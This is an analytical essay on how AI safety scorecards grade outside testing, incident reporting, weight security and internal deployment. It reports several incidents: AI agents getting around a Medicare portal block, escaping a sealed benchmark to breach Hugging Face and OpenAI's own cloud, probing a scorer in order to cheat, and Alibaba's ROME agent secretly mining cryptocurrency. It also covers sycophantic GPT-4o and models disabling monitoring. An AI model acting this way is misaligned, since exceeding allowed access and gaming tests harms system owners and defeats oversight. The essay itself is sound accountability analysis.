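If Heron's developer hands a tester 50 questions and asks for a score, the tester can find only problems the developer had already thought of. A tester who designs their own test might notice that Heron refuses a question in English but answers it in Portuguese.

OpenAI says that independent laboratories do open-ended testing for it using their own methods. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of Opus 4.7 were also open-ended. The evidence for Google DeepMind is a list of broad risk areas, and the evidence for Meta is a list of tasks for each firm. The index's reviewers had little basis for judging who chose the methods, because none of the six survey questions on outside testing covered this.

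### Access

The survey offers five levels of technical access:

1. the ordinary product, with its filters on
2. the model with safety filters switched off
3. a helpful-only or base model, which has no training to refuse harmful requests
4. the ability to train the model further without safety checks
5. direct access to the model's weights or internal activity

OpenAI and Meta gave testers up to the third level of access. Google DeepMind gave them up to the second, so its testers may have met refusals that hid some of Gemini's knowledge. No company reported giving testers either of the top two levels, although a criminal who downloads an open-weight model has both.

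Access can also extend beyond the model. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototype safeguards, its policy on biological content, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. This let the institute look for weak points directly instead of guessing at them. The institute could also read all of Opus 4.7's reasoning when testing that model for misaligned behaviour.

Time and usage limits together determine whether testers see rare behaviour. Suppose Heron tries to switch off its monitoring once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester with three working weeks and a cap of 200 tasks a day can run 3,000 tasks. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

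1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

Doubling the cap would raise the chance to about 45%. If users gave Heron a million tasks a day after its release, it would try to switch off its monitoring about 100 times a day. A clean result from a short test is therefore weak evidence against failures at this rate, and a reader needs to know the number of tasks to interpret it.

Testers also need to keep their questions private. If a company stores the questions, its next model could be trained on them and then do well on the same test without being any safer. Google DeepMind reported that it doesn't log or keep testers' questions and answers unless the testers agree to share them. OpenAI offers to delete the data on request when technically possible, which it sometimes isn't before a release. The institute found no such information for Anthropic or Meta.

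The timing of access also varies. Testers finished work on GPT-5.5 after OpenAI's staff were using it widely, whereas Meta's testers finished before Meta's staff were using the model widely.

### Freedom to publish

Suppose a biologist testing Heron finds that it will give a complete recipe for a toxin if she asks for it in small steps. The company thinks she is exaggerating and releases Heron. It writes in the system card that "external experts tested the model for biological risks". The biologist has signed a non-disclosure agreement, so she can't tell the public what she found, and Heron's users have less accurate information than if nobody had tested it.

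None of the four companies reported letting testers publish all their pre-release findings without company review. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about the public model, but they need its approval to publish pre-release results. This restriction matters because testers usually can't reproduce findings from a helpful-only version on the public model, which refuses harmful requests.

OpenAI also makes the final decision on what its system cards include from testers' reports, although it shows testers any summary in advance so they can check the facts. METR published a report on earlier pre-release work after OpenAI had reviewed it, and said the review had not changed its "conclusions, takeaways or tone". Some findings from government institutes stay private because the institutes prefer it.

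Anthropic lets its testers publish after it has reviewed and possibly redacted their text. Google DeepMind publishes its own high-level summaries and decides what goes in them, so its testers are in the weakest position of the three, at least on paper. Meta summarised Apollo Research's findings in its report on Muse Spark, but the institute found nothing about what Apollo could publish itself.

### The case for paid, confidential testing

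There are strong practical reasons for these confidentiality arrangements. An unreleased model is a valuable trade secret, and a company won't show it to anyone who might describe it to a competitor. Without confidentiality, outsiders could test the model only after its release, when their findings could no longer prevent harm. Some findings, like the jailbreaks that bug bounties reward, are also dangerous to publish.

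Good testing is also expensive because it requires virologists, security specialists and a lot of computing time. If companies paid nothing, only governments and well-funded charities could do the work, leaving even fewer testers than there are now.

Critics reply that the company being tested should not choose the testers, pay them and edit their findings. The index's reviewers said the payments by OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited independence. Anthropic partly agrees. It plans to pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, several companies could pay into one fund and somebody else could assign the testers, so no tester would depend on pleasing one customer.

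Even so, it is hard to justify hiding that testers found a serious problem, that the company disagreed with them, or that it removed evidence from their report.

### The pledge to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. They would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

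Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted Amodei's pledge but argued that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, could not be such a check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away its authority at any time. The comparison with banks is weakest on the last point, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

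Anthropic announced the partnership with Accenture on 18 September. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) stated that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead it. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's reputation.

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors four days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal in computer security and does little harm if it has a fixed limit.

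The companies and the evaluators then argued over publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters later reported, in a story NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

### METR inside Anthropic

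By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

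Other evaluators get less. NDTV described three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. SecureBio has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. This largely fits the Future of Life Institute's definition of independent review, but Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see this information and give the public their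 reasoned conclusions.

The first major test of that approach came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

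The redactions matter more because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might reach a different conclusion from it, and outsiders can't find out. METR had faced fewer problems in the spring, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

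### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could work covertly against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the arrangement's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

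A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns from staff. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could deter people with the most worrying information.

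METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, which includes samples of the model at different stages of training. OpenAI acknowledged the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

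Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had linked it to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, without mentioning the pledge.

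Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who could do neither would struggle to learn what colleagues were worried about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

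Four months is still a big improvement on earlier access. Two METR employees and another researcher had six days on site that summer to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

Transluce has the assignment closest to independent review. It will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models are aligned, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones reported that Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. If Transluce publishes its findings, the Future of Life Institute will have evidence to put in OpenAI's empty cell for independent review. The institute's reviewers will then have to decide how much credit to give a review whose limits OpenAI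 set.

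## How do scorecards judge incident response?

Even good outside testing misses some flaws, so scorecards also consider how a company handles failures when they happen. The FLI Index spreads most of this evidence over three places:

- Question 32 of the company survey asks what the company has prepared for an emergency. This readiness has no indicator of its own.
- *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*, in the Information Sharing domain, covers what the company promises to report and what it has reported so far.
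- *Major Safety Incidents & Response*, in the Current Harms domain, covers publicly reported incidents and what the company did about each one.

In the earlier example, a criminal used the hypothetical model Heron to break into a hospital's network. The survey question covers whether Heron's developer could withdraw the model within hours. The reporting indicator covers whether the developer had promised to tell the authorities, and the incident indicator covers what the developer actually did.

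These criteria probably have little effect on a company's overall grade. If the indicators within each domain are weighted equally, a company that went from an F to an A on both indicators would gain only about 0.14 points.

### What companies have prepared

Question 32 lets a company tick any of five elements, paraphrased here:

1. The company can return all users to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours, and has successfully tested this in the past 12 months, including for internal use.
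2. It can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off a capability, such as web browsing, around the world. It has tested this too.
3. It has held at least one full live drill in the past 12 months.
4. It has a written emergency plan with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
5. It has a 24-hour protocol for contacting the relevant government agencies about specific risks, such as biology or hacking, and knows whom to contact there.

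The first two elements solve different problems. If an update made Heron worse, going back to the earlier version would fix it. If the criminal relied on an ability that earlier versions share, a rollback wouldn't help, but switching off Heron's access to hacking tools might. A named commander matters because someone needs the authority to withdraw a profitable product at any hour. A drill might reveal that only one engineer knows how to withdraw it and that she can't always be reached.

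Z.ai ticked all five elements. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own answers, and the Future of Life Institute published no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta. The table also includes what the institute recorded elsewhere about Anthropic's compliance framework, one of the documents Anthropic cited.

| Element | Z.ai | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Within 12 hours; tested | Rapid; used on GPT-4o in 2025 | No direct answer |
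| Restricting capabilities | Rapid; tested | Rapid; no test mentioned | No direct answer |
| Live drill | Held in the past year | Not mentioned | No direct answer |
| Plan and staff | Plan, commander and duty roster | Plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations | Framework provides for an AI Incident Commander and a response team |
| Government contacts | 24-hour protocol | Not mentioned | Framework covers reports to authorities |

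Z.ai's answer is the most complete, but nobody outside the company has checked it. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is better evidence in one respect, because it happened under real conditions. Anthropic's documents describe a process, but a reviewer can't tell from them whether anyone has rehearsed it. The Future of Life Institute printed a nearly identical answer from Anthropic in December 2025, so the company has now passed up two chances to answer directly.

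In the grading sheet for Current Harms, the institute also mistakenly printed Z.ai's answers under Alibaba Cloud, which didn't return the survey. The full survey results, in a separate appendix, have them in Z.ai's column. The reviewers received both documents, and the institute correctly praised Z.ai's "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" in its summary, so the mistake may not have misled everyone. Z.ai scored 0.88 overall and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so if the mistake helped Alibaba Cloud, correcting it would widen the gap without changing the ranking.

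### Promises to report

The reporting indicator covers information that companies share with governments, other AI companies or the public. The Future of Life Institute gives four examples of what companies should share: successful large-scale misuse, near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but didn't), scheming by models, and newly discovered capabilities that seriously affect national security. For full credit, a company should say which kinds of incident it will report, how it classifies them and when reporting becomes mandatory.

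| Company | Commitment to tell governments | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework covers detecting, classifying and reporting incidents within legal deadlines | Misuse reports in March, August and November 2025; statistics on banned accounts |
| OpenAI | No written policy on notifying anyone about a model that testing shows is too dangerous to release | Eight reports on malicious use, February 2024 to February 2026 |
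| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Report on misuse of Gemini, January 2025 |
| Meta | Will give authorities summaries of its assessments of internal use, "as appropriate" | Will update a model's safety report after a major incident |
| xAI | Nothing found | General aim of transparency; no misuse reports found |
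| Mistral | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Chinese law requires them to report unlawful content and misuse | None recorded |

The institute lists nine reports for OpenAI, but two of the entries link to the same one.

The survey asked whether a written policy requires the company to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for release, even if the company never releases the model. OpenAI answered that it had no such policy. The institute copied this answer into the grading sheet's entry on governments without the question, so a reviewer could easily misread it to mean that OpenAI has no policy on reporting incidents of any kind. California law requires OpenAI to report some incidents regardless of its own policies.

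The Chinese companies have broad legal duties, but these mainly concern unlawful content, and the institute notes that they aren't directly tied to catastrophic risks.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise safety, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and worrying new capabilities. In February 2026, the forum announced that its members had successfully shared such information. It didn't say which companies had done so or what they had shared, so outsiders can't tell how often this has happened.

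Most public incident reports describe how companies caught other people misusing their models. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool. It concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state was using the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and published a report in November. Critics wanted enough technical detail to check its claims. Companies have less reason to publish such reports when the failure is entirely their own.

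A promise to report incidents also depends on who decides whether an event is serious enough to report. In 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to press reports the institute cites, twelve OpenAI employees had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but didn't contact the police, because it saw no credible or imminent plan. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect. Altman later apologised. The company loosened its criteria for contacting the police, which had been too strict, and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement.

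### What counts as an incident

The incident indicator mixes very different events, and the evidence for them varies just as much. Mistral's only entry is the theft by hackers of 450 repositories of its code and training data. DeepSeek's record includes cyberattacks that made it limit registrations. The institute dates these to January 2026 but cites a Reuters article from January 2025. Such attacks are relevant to a company's security but are weak evidence of whether its models harm anyone.

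Many of the entries for OpenAI and Google are lawsuits over deaths. In one, a couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son it was safe to combine two drugs, and that he died of an overdose. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since replaced the version he used. The institute's account of the case includes no court finding.

Even a verdict can be hard to interpret. In New Mexico, a jury found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The penalty was $375 million. Filings in the case also alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had personally approved minors' access to romantic chatbots. Meta disputed this allegation. As the institute reports it, the jury's finding concerned Meta's platforms and didn't mention chatbots, but one of the index's reviewers still cited the verdict in assessing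 Meta.

The most serious allegation concerns a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 175 people in February 2026. Press reports suggested that a US military system containing Claude might have been involved in the targeting. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military was still investigating when the institute published its index. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the model. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model can't detect or contain a failure there, even if it has an emergency plan.

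The institute warns reviewers that its evidence on military use varies in strength, but gives no such warning about its evidence on incidents. Separate labels for allegations, company admissions and court findings would help there.

### Four incidents compared

Four incidents in the index show how differently companies can respond. The table lists detection, containment, notification and correction separately, where the Future of Life Institute recorded them.

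| | OpenAI: flattering GPT-4o | xAI: sexualised images | DeepSeek: exposed database | Alibaba: agent acting without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI found that an update was too agreeable | Journalists and researchers measured the scale | Outside security researchers found it | Alibaba's firewall flagged it |
| Containment | Worldwide rollback | Partial restriction on X | Within about 30 minutes of a warning | Not described |
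| Notification | Public explanation | Public statements; no report to authorities recorded | No reply to the researchers or the press | Research paper |
| Correction | General statement that lessons go into response plans | App could still make the images | Not described | Not described |

In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, found that the model had become overly flattering, restored the previous version and published an explanation. One of the index's reviewers linked such flattery to psychosis and suicide among users. The institute records the rollback as evidence of good preparation but doesn't list the faulty update among OpenAI's incidents. OpenAI deserves credit for reversing its mistake, but a complete record would also include the faulty update, how long it was in use and why testing missed the problem.

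xAI responded much less effectively. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour on X. Researchers estimated that it had made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children. On 4 January, xAI warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences. On 15 January, it announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. At Bloomberg's rate, Grok would have produced almost 1.8 million images in the eleven days between the statements.

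Journalists also found that, despite the restriction, people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. In March, three teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Their claim is unproven, but xAI had already acknowledged the problem by restricting the feature.

Researchers from the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held over a million records, including users' conversations with the chatbot and credentials for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers emailed many addresses and messaged LinkedIn profiles they guessed belonged to employees. Someone locked the database within about half an hour, but DeepSeek never replied. The institute has no information on whether DeepSeek told its users or whether anyone had copied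 the data.

Alibaba's incident happened during training. Without any instruction, an agent called ROME explored internal networks, opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer, and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers running the training had not noticed, but a firewall caught the unusual traffic, which kept coinciding with particular training episodes. Alibaba's researchers then disclosed more than most companies would by describing the incident in a paper about their training system.

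One reviewer credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" the incident, but the institute's description doesn't include what Alibaba changed. The only evidence of a good response procedure in Alibaba's entry comes from survey answers that belong to Z.ai. The reviewer may have relied on something else, such as the paper, but may also have credited Alibaba for Z.ai's drills.

### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

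An incident in June 2026 shows where the notification criteria are weak. It happened after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the July grades don't reflect it.

An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent found a way around the block. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, dates the incident to 18 June and reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

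Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it in a review of its models' behaviour, which it started after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why the government's systems had missed it, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

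The government later released documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used to reconstruct the delay:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agent gets around the block | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach | At most 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for tip-offs | 84 |
| 11 September | Officials notice the email | 85 |

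The news then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Of the 84 days before the email, at least the last 29 came after OpenAI had recorded the breach. Albanese complained to Altman, and OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI needed some time to check what had happened, particularly since it was reviewing many other cases. The delay probably did little damage because the files weren't sensitive. If the files had been medical records, patients would have gone twelve weeks without knowing that someone else's software had opened them.

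The reporting indicator may not cover this kind of breach. There was no large-scale misuse, and nobody has reported that the agent was scheming. The breach might count as a near miss, but a company could argue that it never came close to serious harm. The definitions in California and New York law, which mostly require death, injury or catastrophic risk, probably wouldn't apply either. A better criterion would require a report whenever a model enters a system without permission, however small the damage, because the company often can't judge the damage when only the system's owner knows what the files contain.

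The indicator also omits the owner of the affected system, who most needs to know. It lists governments, other AI companies and the public as recipients of reports. In this case, the owner happened to be a government. But if an agent broke into a private clinic, a company could satisfy the indicator by informing a US agency, without ever telling the clinic.

The survey's question about government contacts looks more useful after this incident. OpenAI hadn't mentioned any such contacts in its answer, and it sent its warning to an inbox open to anyone. Companies could also be asked which countries their contacts cover, because an agent with internet access can cause an incident almost anywhere.

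### Why careful companies seem to have more incidents

The public knows about the Medicare breach because OpenAI went looking for incidents and reported what it found, however late. A company that never looked would have a cleaner record. The number of incidents a company publishes is the product of three things:

published incidents = incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose Heron's developer monitors its model closely and publishes everything it finds, while a competitor does little of either:

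| | Incidents | Share detected | Share disclosed | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | 20 | 80% | 100% | 16 |
| Competitor | 40 | 20% | 25% | 2 |

The competitor had twice as many incidents but published one eighth as many. The count can also be misleading when comparing one company's results across years. If Heron's developer had 30 incidents last year and detected 40% of them, it would have published 12. Publishing 16 this year would look like a decline in safety, although the true number of incidents fell by a third.

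Outsiders correct some of this bias by reporting incidents that companies don't, as they did for xAI and DeepSeek. But journalists and lawyers focus more on famous companies, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in more tragedies than an equally safe one with a million. Dividing incidents by the number of users would make the comparison fairer, if companies published comparable figures on use.

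Companies that publish their models' weights also have an advantage in such counts. Mistral can't monitor a model that a customer runs on its own computers, so it will rarely discover misuse there. Its short record could mean that its models do little harm or that nobody is monitoring how they are used. The index's reviewers faced a similar problem when judging whistleblowing at the lower-ranked companies. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported.

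Incident databases gather reports about many companies in one place. The institute used one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as a source on the theft from Mistral. But a database that relies on press reports can't include incidents the press didn't report. Its totals also depend on how it counts, since Grok's sexualised images could be counted as one incident or three million.

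It can also be unclear which company to attribute an incident to. Several families sued Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google employees, over suicides and other harm to young users. One lawsuit called Google a "co-creator" of the chatbot. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company with its own models. The parties settled in 2026. The institute lists the case under Google DeepMind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a related uncertainty about whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable. Incident databases are therefore more useful for learning how AI systems fail than for ranking the companies that make them.

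### Better ways to grade incidents

One remedy is to give companies credit for reporting near misses. Aviation has done this for decades, because airlines can learn from a near collision without waiting for a crash. If Heron's developer published 40 near misses and two harmful incidents, while a competitor published only two harmful incidents, Heron's developer would probably be the one watching more carefully for problems.

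The FLI Index's reporting indicator encourages companies to publish near misses, but its incident indicator also counts events that caused only potential harm. Alibaba could therefore gain credit in Information Sharing for publishing ROME's behaviour and lose credit in Current Harms for the behaviour itself. The institute could fix this by using near misses only to judge how openly a company reports and how well it responds. It would have to define near misses narrowly, or a company could earn credit by publishing hundreds of trivial errors. A useful report would also include the cause and the changes the company made.

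Scorecards could also grade response times, though the result depends on when they start counting. DeepSeek's half-hour response would earn an excellent grade if timed from Wiz's warning, but nobody has said how long the database had been open before that. Timing from detection also favours companies that don't look for incidents, because they can't be late in reporting what they haven't found. For the Medicare breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days from detection but 84 from the event, and a scorecard should publish both figures. It should also judge whether the response worked. xAI's first statement, for example, came quickly but restricted nothing.

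A harder problem is estimating how many incidents a company misses. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and release them, then see how many fish in a second catch have tags. Suppose users, journalists and victims report ten serious incidents involving Heron, and six of them were already in the developer's internal log. The developer then detects roughly 60% of incidents. If its log contains 30, the true total is about

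30 ÷ 0.6 = 50.

The estimate assumes that the incidents outsiders find are typical. Both groups are more likely to notice spectacular failures, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. The method also requires access to the company's log. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to get that access, and could publish the detection rate without revealing details of the incidents.

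The grading of readiness would be the easiest to improve. The survey could ask for the date of each company's last drill, how long the rollback took and what went wrong, instead of asking companies to tick a box. Reviewers would learn much more from a company that reported a nine-hour rollback and two broken procedures than from Z.ai's five ticks. The institute could also run a small test itself by calling each company's emergency contact on a Sunday night and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can withdraw a model.

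## Do the criteria cover security and use inside the company?

Most testing criteria are written for the case where a company tests a model, adds safeguards and then releases it under its own control. Those safeguards don't apply if someone steals the model first, or if the model does harm before its release.

A trained model is stored as weights, which are files containing billions of numbers. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters, and can train it to stop refusing requests. If a spy stole Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, the developer couldn't close the spy's account, fix a jailbreak or roll Heron back. Tests of Heron's safeguards would then be of little use for judging the risk, but tests of the helpful-only version would still be useful because that version is almost exactly what the spy would have.

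### Protecting the weights

The Future of Life Institute looks at how companies assess the hacking risks from their models, but doesn't grade how well they protect the models' weights. Heron's developer, for example, could measure Heron's hacking ability very well and still keep the weights on a server that any employee can copy from.

SaferAI scores the security commitments in companies' safety frameworks. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included some commitment to protect model weights, so a scorer has to judge how specific each commitment is. AI Lab Watch also considered what companies did, and gave them very low marks for security. But Stein-Perlman could credit only public information, so a company with a low mark could have had weak security, or strong security that it hadn't disclosed.

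Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a few details that wouldn't help one. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A grader would also want to know how many people can still copy the weights. A company could publish that number or have an outside security firm confirm that it is below some limit.

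### Use before release

A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model's earlier use inside the company. Suppose Heron finishes training in January, engineers start using it in February, outsiders test it in April and the public gets it in May. If the outsiders discover that Heron sometimes disables monitoring software, it could already have been doing so on the developer's own systems for two months.

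Meta had outsiders finish testing Muse Spark before the model was widely used inside the company, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-5.5. Testing first reduces the risk only if Meta would have held back internal use after a bad result.

The FLI Index applies its indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations only to released models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so its tests of the model wouldn't count toward the indicator.

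Safeguards can also be weaker inside a company than outside it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself" among the company's goals. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on Anthropic contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. This doesn't show that any contractor asked for such help, but outside tests of the filters on Anthropic's public products couldn't have found the gap.

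The FLI Index has one indicator directly on internal use, *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions*. It belongs to the Existential Safety domain, where no company scored above a D+. The institute's survey has three questions on internal deployment, compared with 16 on whistleblowing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

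OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability on the benchmark ExploitGym. It ran the models without their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. The models got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in this group from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

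OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did | Days from start of break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue | 14 before |
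| 5 July | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | 4 before |
| 19 July | After a further alert, staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face's disclosure and told the company | 9 after |

OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed the signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, the detection system worked and the people on call investigated, but they let the test continue. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had escalation thresholds and on-call rotations, but a grader couldn't have told from that answer how the staff would decide.

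The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark, and many had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way. As METR understood it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so much simpler cheating would have worked.

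Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including access keys. Containing agents during tests therefore also matters for protecting model weights, because an agent under test starts inside the company network that a thief would have to break into.

METR's findings are about the agents' behaviour. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should establish which safeguards were active and whether the company's countermeasures would address the causes. The public still has mainly OpenAI's own account of those points.

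### Anthropic's incidents

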